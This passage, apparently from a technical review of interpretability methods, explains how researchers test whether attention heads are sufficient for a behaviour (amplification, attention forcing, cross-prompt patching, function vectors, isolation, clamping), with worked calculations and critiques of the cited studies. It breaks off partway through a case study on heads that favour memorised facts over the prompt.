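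Multiplying a tiny attention weight has little effect, since 0.001 times 8 is only 0.008. Adding a bias of 5 to the attention score would raise the same weight to 0.13, because e^5 is about 148, and forcing the weight can raise it to any level. Biasing and forcing can therefore show whether a silent head can contribute, but they do so by making it attend to something it normally ignores.

### Direct and indirect effects

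The worked example includes only the direct effect, in which the head's vector stays in the residual stream until the unembedding converts it into logits. Later heads and MLPs also take their inputs from that stream, so amplifying the head changes what they compute. This is the indirect effect, and an amplification test normally measures the two effects together.

Later layers can offset part of the head's effect. If they subtract 0.3 for every 0.5 that the amplification adds, the logit difference before normalisation becomes −1.5 + 0.2(α − 1), and the answer flips above α = 8.5 instead of 4. This is a simple case of self-repair. In other cases nearly all of the effect is indirect, as with the heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the name movers' attention to John.

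Apart from the final normalisation, the direct effect grows in proportion to the multiplier, so a researcher can calculate it from one run of the unmodified model. Indirect effects need not be proportional, because each later layer normalises its input and later heads pass their scores through a softmax. Doubling the multiplier may more than double the response of later components or barely change it. To separate the two effects, a researcher can amplify the head while holding all later components at their outputs from the unmodified run, which leaves only the direct effect.

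Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, chose heads using a direct measure and then tested them through their indirect effects. They studied models that accept both images and text. In their prompts, the image and the text supported different answers, and an instruction told the model which source to follow. To score a head, they added its output to the residual stream entering its layer, applied the unembedding, and recorded how far the result favoured the answer from the instructed source. They then amplified the 40 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, at the instruction's token positions.

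The models generate their answers at later positions, so this amplification could affect an answer only if later heads carried the information forward. In another experiment that supports this route, the models followed the instruction far less often when the researchers stopped the generated tokens from attending to it in the deeper layers.

### Why dose-response curves rise, flatten and collapse

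Zhang and colleagues amplified the heads only on prompts where the model had failed to follow the instruction, so the starting rate was 0%. The probability of sufficiency (PS) for a given multiplier α is the share of these prompts on which the model then followed the instruction. PS rose to nearly 60% for both instructions to follow the image and instructions to follow the text, then levelled off. Amplifying the same number of random heads had much less effect. At larger multipliers, PS fell to 49.7% for text instructions and 51.0% for image instructions at α = 10, and was close to zero by α = 18.

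Such a curve usually rises gradually because the answer flips suddenly on each prompt, but at different multipliers on different prompts. In the worked example the answer flips at 4, but it would flip at 2 if the rest of the model contributed −1.0, and at 20 if it contributed −10. The curve shows the share of prompts that have flipped, so it is steepest where the most prompts flip.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a threshold. They argue that once the signal is strong enough to settle the choice between image and text, strengthening it further adds little. This explains why flipped prompts stay flipped, but not why about 40% of prompts never flip. Normalisation may cap the heads' influence before it outweighs the rest of the model, or the model may be failing on those prompts for reasons these heads don't affect. Some prompts may also need so much amplification to flip that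 the model breaks down first.

Normalisation also helps explain the collapse. In the worked example, everything apart from the amplified head falls to 53% of its normal strength at α = 8, and to 10% at α = 50. This weakens information the model still needs, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Suppose that, before normalisation, the rest of the model scores Mary 6.0 above an unrelated word, while the unamplified head scores the unrelated word 0.2 above Mary. Above α = 30, the unrelated word has the higher total score. Mary is still well ahead of John, so the logit difference looks like a success even though the model would output neither name. Later layers make the collapse worse because their inputs are now unlike any they received in training.

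A rate near zero at α = 18 could therefore mean that the models returned to the wrong source or that they stopped giving sensible answers, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Zhang and colleagues describe the collapse as destabilising the model's choice between sources, which seems fair but leaves open which one happened.

The effect also depends on how many heads are amplified. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote captions for photographs accompanied by misleading text, it scored 18.6 on CIDEr, which compares the wording with human captions. Amplifying 10, 20 and 30 of the selected heads changed the score to 19.9, 24.3 and 23.5, respectively, while amplifying random heads left it between 18.6 and 18.8. Amplifying the selected heads made almost no difference to the score on SPICE, which compares the objects and relations that captions mention.

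In the main experiment, five of the 40 heads ranked highly for both image and text instructions, but amplifying those five alone had little effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they must work together with more specialised heads. That may be right, but the effect may also have been small because the test amplified only five heads instead of 40.

### Small multipliers on a whole benchmark

Su and colleagues multiply the outputs of a small group of heads by a single factor, s, a method of output scaling they call Scalar Attention Module Intervention. They choose the heads by averaging the model's internal vectors over prompts that share a concept, then finding the heads whose outputs are closest in direction to that average.

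For reasoning, Su and colleagues used the first 100 questions in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, and selected five heads in each model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.61% to 85.44% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with s = 1.4, and from 54.36% to 56.71% for Gemma-7B with s = 1.2, an average gain of 1.6 percentage points.

This is weak evidence that the heads are sufficient for better reasoning. The test set has 1,319 questions, so the gains amount to about 11 more correct answers for Llama and 31 for Gemma. The researchers found s by trying a range of values, which tends to overstate a gain unless the final score comes from questions not used in the search. They also chose the heads using questions from the test set, though not the answers. Llama's score on MBPP+, a programming test, fell by 1.8 points, more than twice its gain on GSM8K. Su and colleagues reasonably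 treat the changes on other tests as minor, but then Llama's gain of 0.83 points should be treated the same way. Their main comparison is with the unmodified model, but scaling five random heads by the same factor would have been a more informative control.

Su and colleagues' much smaller multipliers aren't comparable to the α = 10 in Zhang and colleagues' study, because Su and colleagues scaled the heads at every position, including every step of a long written solution, while Zhang and colleagues scaled theirs only at the instruction. The effect of a multiplier also depends on how strong the heads' outputs normally are. A more useful measure of the size of the change is the length of the added vector, (α − 1) · h_i, relative to the length of the stream. In the worked example, a multiplier of 8 makes a very large change because it adds a vector of length 14 to a stream whose length was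 about 10.

### Where added attention comes from

Adding a bias before the softmax has a different side effect, because any attention one token gains has to come from others. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) measured which tokens lose attention.

Das gave three audio language models recordings in which six people spoke in turn, and asked each model to describe what one of them talked about. The models described the right speaker in 6 to 16% of trials, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. Das then chose 100 heads in each model, less than a tenth of the total. For these heads, Das added a bias of B to the attention scores for every token in a chosen speaker's segment and subtracted B from the scores for the other five segments. With a very large B, the models described the chosen speaker in 90.7 to 99.0% of trials.

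In one of the models, Ultravox, the effect levelled off early. Accuracy was 98.7% at B = 5 and 99.0% at B = 10,000. By then, however, most of the extra attention was no longer coming from the other speakers:

| Bias B | From the other five segments | From the prompt's text | From the attention sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3% | 41.6% | 41.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.9% | 36.8% | 56.3% |

At B = 2, by contrast, the other segments supplied 82.1% of it.

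A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a head gives 2% of its attention to the chosen segment, 10% to the other segments, 40% to the prompt and 48% to the sink. With B = 2, the chosen segment's share rises to 14%, and about 71% of the increase comes from the other segments. With B = 5, its share rises to 77%. The other segments started with only 10%, so they can supply only about 13% of this increase, and the rest comes from the prompt and the sink.

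At the strength where this intervention works best in Ultravox, less than a fifth of what it does is move attention from the wrong speakers to the right one. Das points out that biasing only the attention sink would show how much of the effect comes from reducing attention to the sink, but did not run that test. The result still shows that changing these heads' attention can redirect the description, but not whether extra attention to the chosen speaker is enough by itself.

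Das also recorded how often an automatic judge could match the description to any speaker, which helps to distinguish a wrong answer from a breakdown. In Ultravox, intervening on a second set of heads, chosen by how much attention they gave the relevant segment, produced the right description in 1.7% of trials. The judge could not match the description to any speaker in 69.7% of trials, compared with 40.0% without an intervention, so most of the failures were not descriptions of the wrong speaker. The same check would help to explain the collapse at α = 18 in Zhang and colleagues' study.

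### Forcing attention down and up

A method called Modifying Heads sets a head's attention to a fixed level instead of multiplying it. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* to study how translation models choose pronouns. English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the grammatical gender of the noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. The researchers gave the models several translations that differed only in the pronoun and counted how often the models scored the correct one highest.

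For each head, they fixed the total attention from the pronoun to the noun at a level C. If the noun has n tokens, each gets the new match score:

log( C / (n · (1 − C)) · Σ exp(score of each other token) )

The other tokens keep their original scores. The softmax then gives the noun a total weight of C, split equally among its tokens, and divides the remaining 1 − C among the other tokens in their original proportions. For a noun with one token, this is the same as the prompt-dependent bias above.

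Setting C to 0.01 tests whether the model needs the head to attend to the noun. Setting it to 0.99 tests whether more attention would help. Mąka and colleagues sorted the heads that showed some sign of involvement by their responses:

| Normally attends to the noun? | Accuracy at C = 0.01 | Accuracy at C = 0.99 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Falls | Rises | The model needs the head, and more attention helps |
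| Yes | Falls | Does not rise | The head already helps as much as it can |
| Yes | Does not fall | Rises | The head attends too weakly on some examples, and other heads cover for it on the rest |
| Yes | Does not fall | Does not rise | The head serves some other purpose |
| No | Does not fall | Rises | The head could help but the model doesn't use it this way |

The most responsive head in a small English–German model was in its last decoder layer. In a version that translated single sentences, setting C to 0.99 raised accuracy from 81.46% to 87.17%, and setting C to 0.01 lowered it by more than 10 points. When the researchers tried five values of C across the range in another version, accuracy changed steadily in one direction for most heads. They also found heads that gave little attention to the noun but still improved accuracy by 2 or 3 points at C = 0.99. Multiplying the output of such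 a head would probably not have revealed this effect, because the original output contained little information about the noun.

When Mąka and colleagues forced two heads at once in English–German translation, the combined gain usually fell less than 20% short of the sum of the separate gains, so the heads' contributions were mostly separate. They also retrained the query and key weights of individual heads to attend to the noun more strongly without an intervention. In the single-sentence version, retraining the most responsive head raised accuracy to 86.42%, nearly the same as under forcing, and barely changed general translation quality. In a version that used three previous sentences as context, retraining gained only 3 points, compared with 7 for forcing. The retraining results show that part of the benefit doesn't depend on an artificial intervention.

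Results at C = 0.99 are harder to interpret than those at the other setting because the other tokens share only 1% of the head's attention, so the intervention also removes most of the information the head normally gets from them. Mąka and colleagues therefore disregard falls in accuracy at 0.99. In a follow-up on language models, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) argue that an improvement does have a precise meaning, since the head attended more to the chosen token. But an improvement could also come from the head attending less to a misleading token. Forcing the same head to attend to an unrelated word would help distinguish these explanations.

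One of the follow-up's results suggests the concern is real. The researchers tested the Mary and John task on EuroLLM 1.7B, which chose the correct name 99.9% of the time. Because accuracy had almost no room to improve, they measured the logit difference, which was 5.26. The largest gain, more than 57%, came from forcing a head at the final position to attend to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The head may lower the score of names it attends to, or forcing it may have stopped it from attending to something unhelpful. Another head raised the logit difference when forced to attend to any of five positions. That is hard to explain by the information at one of those positions, but easier if the benefit came partly from what the head no longer attended to.

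The follow-up also shows that averages can hide what happens on individual prompts. The researchers calculated how a small increase in attention would affect a measure of EuroLLM 1.7B's errors at different values of C. The average estimated effect changed steadily as C rose, but the effect on individual examples often did not. Sometimes it changed sign, so that more attention helped at one value of C and hurt at another. Maka and colleagues also found heads that attended strongly to the relevant word but made no significant difference to accuracy at any value of C. They suspect that other heads had the same function, though a flat curve can have other causes.

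## Sufficiency tests that supply a head's signal or isolate it

Amplifying a head only scales what it already outputs on a given prompt, so it can't add information about the answer that the output lacks. Suppose a model sees two arbitrary words, A and B, and has to supply a third. The answer is A if the rule is ABA and B if the rule is ABB. Nothing in the prompt indicates which rule applies, so no head's output can contain that information, and amplifying a head can't make its output reliably favour the right answer.

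Some sufficiency tests check whether a head could produce the answer if it had the right information, which a researcher has to take from somewhere else, usually another prompt. Others supply nothing new and instead remove most of the model around the head. A head can easily pass one kind of test and fail the other.

### Copying head outputs from another prompt

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used the ABA and ABB task to test heads of the kind Yang and colleagues had found in larger models. These include symbolic induction heads, which work out which part of the pattern comes next, and retrieval heads, which turn that into a word. The small model Gemma 2-2B got 99% of answers right with ten worked examples in the prompt, but followed the ABA rule 1% of the time with no examples.

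Wessel ran the model on prompts with ten examples and saved the outputs of 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads at the last token. Patching these outputs into prompts with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 7.5% to 72.5% for ABB. Patching the same number of random heads gave accuracies of 0.5% for ABA and 8.5% for ABB. Given the same two words, the model tended to answer A when the outputs came from ABA examples and B when they came from ABB examples, which amplification could not have caused.

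The source and target prompts ended with the same two words, so the retrieval heads may simply have supplied the answer. Wessel argues against this because patching the retrieval heads alone gave only 17.5% for ABA. But it gave 42.5% for ABB, so supplying the answer probably accounts for some of the effect. Better evidence comes from patching only the symbolic induction heads, using source prompts with the same rule but entirely different words. ABA accuracy in Gemma still rose to 23%, compared with 31% when the words matched. In Llama 3.1 8B, different words worked as well as matching ones. These heads must therefore carry some information about the rule itself.

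In a 2023 experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, copying the outputs of six heads from runs on harmful requests into runs on harmless ones made the model refuse the harmless requests. The heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, because other parts of the model could also trigger it.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B solve arithmetic word problems either step by step or by answering immediately. They saved head outputs from the tokens of the step-by-step solution and pasted them into the immediate-answer run, just after "The answer is". No single head moved the output meaningfully toward the step-by-step result, but a combined set of heads did.

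A written solution contains intermediate results and eventually the answer, so the copied outputs may simply have carried one of these numbers. To check this, Dura and colleagues also copied outputs from solutions to different problems. The effect was weaker, and random activations did not reproduce it. The copied signal seems to have been partly specific to the problem and partly more general.

Patching a head's whole output doesn't show whether the important difference is in where the head attends or in what it reads there. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images, tests these separately with two patches. The first recalculates a head's attention scores using keys from the source image, which changes where the head attends. The second keeps the target's attention weights but replaces the value vectors of chosen tokens, which changes what the head reads.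 The researchers selected heads on one set of prompt pairs, tested them once on another set, and repeated every patch on random heads.

### Function vectors

An output copied from one prompt carries that prompt's particular words along with anything more general. Averaging over many prompts removes much of the particular content. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used this idea to study in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Their tasks included giving a word's opposite and naming a country's capital. The procedure has five steps:

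1. For each head, average its output at the last token over prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. Run the model on prompts in which the answers to the examples are shuffled, so that the task is unclear.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Choose the heads with the largest average effect across tasks, and add together their average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.
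5. Add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads. Accuracy rose sharply in all three of the models they compared:

| Model | No examples | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
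| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These averages over six tasks include only questions that the model answers correctly after seeing ten examples, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. For GPT-J without examples, the totals give a probability of sufficiency (PS) between 0.55 and 0.61. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After a prompt of the form "The word 'x' means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

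Two results suggest that function vectors work mostly by triggering further computation in later layers, rather than simply by raising the logits of likely answers. First, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that favoured the same 100 top words as the originals when passed through the unembedding. For antonyms, the rebuilt vector achieved only 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. For capitals, where the original vector favours words such as "Moscow" and "Paris", the rebuilt vector achieved 58.1%, compared with 83.2%. Second, function vectors had much less effect in late layers.

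Wessel tested this dependence directly. In Gemma 2-2B, a function vector built from 29 heads raised ABA accuracy without examples from 1% to 86%. When Wessel also removed the 9 retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%. The vector is thus sufficient only if the retrieval heads are there to use it. The effect also depended heavily on dose:

| Multiplier on the function vector | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
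|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA accuracy | 2% | 22% | 55% | 86% | 84.5% | 21.5% |

The heads' summed average output had almost no effect at a multiplier of 1. The 86% result required a multiplier of 25, so it shows what the signal can do when greatly amplified. A random vector of the same length as the amplified one produced no correct answers, so the size of the change alone can't explain the result.

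Later work found that this kind of intervention works for many tasks and models, but not all. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using vectors taken from the whole residual stream instead of individual heads. Vectors for forming the past tense achieved 82 to 98% accuracy. Vectors for naming a word's broader category achieved 90% in one Gemma model but only 8.5% in one Llama model. Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and multiplier for each case, which tends to overstate it. Vectors worked best on tasks the model could already do fairly well without examples, which supports the view that they draw on existing abilities.

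Nadaf also applied the unembedding to the residual stream at intermediate layers of the unmodified model. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though Nadaf could not find the correct answer at any layer this way. A researcher who selects only heads whose outputs point directly toward the answer could therefore miss heads with a useful signal.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that adding function vectors did not get Gemma 3 models to perform tasks without examples. Wessel and Nadaf both succeeded with Gemma 2, so the failure could come from a difference between the models or in how the researchers built the vectors.

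### Testing whether a head carries a computation

A prompt without examples doesn't specify the task, so a signal copied into it has little to compete with. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested a harder case, where the target prompt already specifies a different computation. The study covers Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and five types of questions: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times.

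Quirke arranges evidence about a head's role in a ladder of four tests:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- **Ablation reversal:** after removing the head, putting back its own output at certain tokens repairs the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the source prompt's computation.

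To find candidates, Quirke set each head's output to zero and looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on one family of questions much more than on the others. The heads that Qwen uses for clock times looked promising. Removing the top five lowered the log-probability of the correct answer on clock-time questions by 1.875 nats, cutting its probability to about 15% of the original value. The largest loss for any other family was 0.486 nats.

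The leading head was L0H0, the first head in the first layer. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens. Qwen therefore needs this head while it processes the question.

Quirke then copied L0H0's output from a question about adding hours to a time into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the source question's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as probable. This does not show that the patch transferred addition, because the increase was even larger, at 1.338, in a control where both questions used the same operation. Incorrect answers and impossible times also became more probable. Quirke concludes that the patch moved general information about the source prompt rather than the operation. That is plausible for a head in the first layer, which can read only the prompt's tokens and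 their positions.

Other heads that repaired their own damage at the prompt's tokens did no better, and most had almost no effect when Quirke moved their outputs to another prompt:

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired at prompt tokens | Change in source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
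| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

The ladder makes these failures look more surprising than they are. Restoring a head's output at every token would undo the ablation by definition, so ablation reversal shows where the model needs the output but not what information the output contains. A head could pass this test while producing the same output for "before" and "after" questions, and moving that output between them would then change nothing.

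Decodability has a similar problem. A classifier using L25H12 identified the type of date question only 56% of the time, and one using a leading comparison head in Mistral identified the type of comparison only 4% of the time. In both cases, the selected heads revealed which family a question belonged to, but the transfer was supposed to move different information.

The five heads for digit questions in Llama provide a better test. Using one of them, L28H19, a classifier could tell 92% of the time which kind of number the question was about, such as odd or prime. Copying all five heads' outputs from the second half of the prompt raised the source answer's log-probability by 0.160, but changed the model's answer in only 1.3% of cases.

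Quirke also found a part of one Qwen head's output that carried information about ordering, such as "largest" or "smallest". Injecting it into a later layer at strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 raised the source answer's log-probability by 0.067, 0.127 and 0.222, respectively. Even the strongest injection flipped none of the answers on ten prompts that Quirke chose because the model was nearly undecided on them. The log-probability changed about as much in controls where the source and target shared the same answer.

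#### Could the test have detected a transfer?

A failed test shows little unless the test is able to succeed, so Quirke ran two positive controls. In Qwen, adding a function vector to prompts that left the task open raised the success rate on comparison questions from 0.267 to 0.800. Adding the same vector gave a success rate of 0 when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

For the other control, Quirke trained three copies of a tiny two-layer model to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. In one copy, the residual stream at the token naming the operation carried a compact signal for that operation. Adding the difference between the two operations' average signals made the model switch operations 94% of the time, versus 33% for the best random vector of equal length. The other two copies had no such strong signal, so Quirke could not use them to check whether the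 test works.

Quirke also tried to make Qwen switch between addition and subtraction inside longer expressions such as (a + b) × c. A classifier could easily read the operation from the residual stream, but adding the corresponding direction produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as 10.9%. The injection also had very little effect of any kind when switching one of the two ways, which makes that half of the result weaker.

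Quirke draws cautious conclusions from these results. The full set of transfer controls covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family, with 25 questions per family and fixed wording. Most of the head-transfer results have no confidence intervals. The study did not test whether MLPs or larger combinations of heads carry the operation. Most importantly, neither positive control involved an attention head overriding an explicit instruction in a full-sized model, which is where the negative results occurred. The study gives good reason not to infer transfer from the other three tests, but it doesn't rule out that some head carries a transferable operation.

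### Keeping a few heads and removing the rest

An isolation test leaves the prompt unchanged and removes everything outside a chosen set of heads. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) compared isolation with ordinary removal in three models that process images. The models had to predict how two objects were positioned, such as whether one was to the left or right of the other. Each image had a counterpart with the two objects swapped.

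The researchers first patched each head's output between partner images and ranked the heads by how far this restored the source image's answer. They then either kept or removed the top-ranked heads, replacing removed outputs with averages, and calculated:

faithfulness = (D with the chosen heads removed or kept − D with all heads removed) / (D for the full model − D with all heads removed)

Here D is the average logit difference. A faithfulness of 1 means the model performs as usual, and 0 means it does no better than with every head removed.

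The two tests gave very different results. In Ministral3-3B, removing just 7 of the 832 heads in the language part of the model reduced faithfulness to below 0.1. Across the three models, the median number of heads needed was between 0.4% and 1.0% of the total. But when Stöhr and colleagues kept the top heads and removed the others, faithfulness was zero for most set sizes and exceeded 0.5 only when they kept 71 to 100% of the heads. They repeated the analysis with random rankings and found that the results depended on which heads were in the set, not only on how many.

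*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar imbalance in four language models by testing connections between components instead of whole heads. Removing the 20 most important connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, although the sets of connections sufficient in isolation were often large.

Stöhr and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across the model. They may be right, but isolation would probably have failed even if only a few heads distinguished left from right, because those heads depend on others to identify the objects and process the question. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) makes this objection after trying isolation on a model with 1,600 heads. Replacing about 1,560 of them with averages removes the general processing that the remaining heads depend on.

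*Characterize Then Distill* instead uses a "knock-in" test, which inserts the chosen heads' clean outputs while holding everything else at its values from a corrupted run. In this test, forty heads recovered 0.86 of the model's decision. Unlike ordinary patching, a knock-in doesn't let the other components respond to the inserted outputs, so self-repair can't hide the effect. However, the test also misses any effect that depends on those components responding.

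The patching results of Stöhr and colleagues also suggest that a few heads carry the crucial information. In Gemma3-4B, the best head had a recovery score of 1.0, which normally means that copying its output fully restores the source image's answer. The target image showed the opposite arrangement, so patching can override what a prompt specifies, at least when the head carries an answer such as "left". The test of Quirke's heads was more demanding, because they would have had to carry an operation that later layers could apply to different numbers.

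The same study includes a form of amplification. For each selected head, the researchers found the direction v, of length 1, that best separated opposite answers, such as "left" and "right", in its average outputs. They then changed the head's output h according to how far it lay from its overall average μ:

h becomes h + α · ((h − μ) · v) · v

Here α = 0 leaves the head unchanged. At the chosen setting of α = 2.75, the part of the head's deviation along v becomes 3.75 times as large. The formula barely changes a head whose output is close to its average. Amplifying 1 head in Gemma raised average accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, 7 heads in Ministral raised it by 6.5, and 12 heads in InternVL3.5-4B raised it by 1.4. InternVL was already at 96.5%, so it had little room to improve. Amplifying random sets of the same size did not reproduce the gains. Heads that were far from sufficient in isolation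 could therefore improve the behaviour when amplified in an otherwise intact model.

#### When small circuits work alone

Isolation is more successful in small models with simple tasks. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model to match a handwritten character to one it had just seen and repeat that character's label. The model reached 98% accuracy with the first layer intact and only one of the second layer's eight heads kept. Removing only that head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, because the other heads compensated. This is the reverse of the result in Stöhr and colleagues' models, and it resembles an OR circuit, where either input is enough.

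Other heads may work only in combination. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined a 16-head model that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. One head alone achieved 88.6% of the full model's AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5, so that percentage overstates how well the head performs. A different head raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947 when the researchers added it to four others, and they think it works only when those earlier heads are present.

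Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, provide the clearest example of a small circuit that works in isolation. They studied ESM2-8M, a six-layer model that predicts missing amino acids in proteins. Most proteins begin with methionine, and the model nearly always predicts it when the first amino acid is hidden. Head L6H8 writes the methionine signal, while the earlier head L1H8 helps it to recognise that it is at the start of the protein. The researchers removed the other components' contributions at the hidden position and tested what was left:

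| Heads | Methionine predictions restored |
|---|---|
| L6H8 alone | 5% |
| L1H8 alone | 50% |
| Both outputs calculated separately and added | 15% |
| Both heads working together | 100% |

The two heads passed partly because the full model still processed the rest of the protein and the special start token. When Jedryszek and Crook removed components at every position, the circuit also needed MLPs from early layers. In isolation, the circuit predicted methionine at 41% of positions inside proteins, but the full model never did in the same test. Isolation had removed the full model's other circuits, which favour other amino acids at those positions.

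Copying L6H8's output into another sequence gave the opposite result. In sequences made of one repeated amino acid, such as a long chain of alanine, the model sometimes ranks that amino acid first and methionine second. Jedryszek and Crook inserted L6H8's output from sequences where the model did predict methionine, but this didn't change the prediction in any of the repetitive sequences. They describe the insertion as artificially strengthening the circuit. However, they had also found that the methionine logit stays roughly constant while the alanine logit rises, so the inserted output was probably similar to the one it replaced. Multiplying L6H8's output by 3 or 4 would have better tested whether a stronger signal could make the model predict methionine.

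A third design leaves most of the model in place. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, look for the smallest set of heads such that, after removing the whole set, putting any K of them back restores a chosen share of the lost performance. In their experiments on Gemma-9B, K was 10 and the share was only 25%. They measured performance by how well a simple classifier separated correct from incorrect sentences using the model's final internal vectors, not by the model's own answers. A set can therefore count as sufficient even if the model still answers badly.

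### Clamping activations during training

Singh and colleagues also tested sufficiency while training their two-layer model. They held chosen activations at fixed or ideal values throughout, a method they call clamping. They took the idea from optogenetics, which uses light to control selected neurons.

Early in training, the model guessed between the two labels in its prompt and was right about half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose suddenly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed. To find out what caused the delay, the researchers supplied finished parts of the induction circuit from the start and watched how the model learned the rest:

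| Part supplied from the start | What happened to learning |
|---|---|
| Perfect attention to the previous token in the first layer | The sudden improvement remained, with much the same shape |
| The entire first-layer step | The sudden improvement took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000 |
| Everything needed to match the character | The model learned to copy the label smoothly, with no plateau |

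Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts develop together: passing information forward from the previous token, matching the character, and copying its label. They illustrate the delay in learning with a product of three quantities. If all three are close to zero, increasing one barely changes the product, so learning is slow until the others have grown. The tests also helped explain why harder data delayed learning. More characters slowed the matching step, and more labels slowed the copying step.

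A positive result from clamping means that supplying one part is enough to speed up or smooth the learning of the others. Clamping differs from transplanting a finished head into an early checkpoint, as Dahiya and Blondin did, because the rest of the model has time to adapt to the supplied part. This adaptation is also a weakness, since a model that trains around ideal activations may develop differently from one that has to learn them. Clamping also requires training a model repeatedly, which is practical for a two-layer model but very expensive for a large language model.

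### How the tests compare

| Test | What the researcher supplies | What happens to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | A stronger version of the head's own output | Runs as usual |
| Cross-prompt patching | The head's output from another prompt, at normal strength | Runs as usual on the target prompt |
| Function vector | The summed average outputs of several heads, sometimes multiplied | Runs as usual |
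| Knock-in | Clean outputs for the chosen heads | Stays at its values from a corrupted run |
| Isolation | Nothing | The other heads' outputs become averages or zeros |
| Clamping | Chosen activations throughout training | Learns around them |

A small calculation shows how three of these tests can disagree about the same head. Take two separate models, one with a head A and the other with a head B. In each, the rest of the model contributes −2 to the logit difference between Mary and John on the target prompt. Head A contributes +0.2 there but +3 on the source prompt, and it needs a signal from an earlier head to contribute anything. Head B contributes +1 on both prompts and needs no other head. Ignoring normalisation and any response from later layers, the logit differences are:

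| Test | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify the output by 4 | −1.2 (John) | +2 (Mary) |
| Patch the output from the source prompt | +1 (Mary) | −1 (John) |
| Isolate the head, with the rest contributing 0 | 0 (neither) | +1 (Mary) |

Head A resembles the symbolic induction heads in Gemma 2-2B on a prompt without examples. Only patching shows that it can carry the right signal, because the target prompt doesn't provide that signal. Head B behaves like the methionine circuit in ESM2-8M, although that circuit needs two heads. Patching head B fails because the target already contains the same signal. Isolation succeeds because it removes the competing signals, but only amplification shows that head B's signal could outweigh them while they are present.

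## A worked case: heads that favour memorised facts over the prompt

Suppose a prompt states "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland. A language model can repeat London or recall Warsaw from its training data. Several research groups have looked for the attention heads that determine which answer the model gives, and tested them by scaling. Later groups reran the experiments with new controls. They reproduced the effect of amplification in the models where it was first reported, but the most natural explanation for it did not hold up.

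### Finding a memory head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied the conflict between memorised facts and the prompt mainly in Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads (24 layers of 16). They made 62,992 prompts by pairing countries with the wrong capitals. They counted an answer as memorised if it contained the real capital, and as in-context if it contained the false one.

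To choose heads, Yu and colleagues sampled 100 prompts on which the model gave the memorised answer and 100 on which it gave the in-context answer. They passed each head's output through the unembedding and compared the resulting logits for the memorised and in-context cities. Many heads varied from batch to batch, but some consistently favoured one kind of answer. They scaled the value vectors of these candidates by a range of multipliers on the same 200 prompts and kept the heads for which scaling changed the most answers. They called head 15.7 the memory head. The in-context head is 19.14 in their main results, but elsewhere they also label it 19.4 and 19.12.

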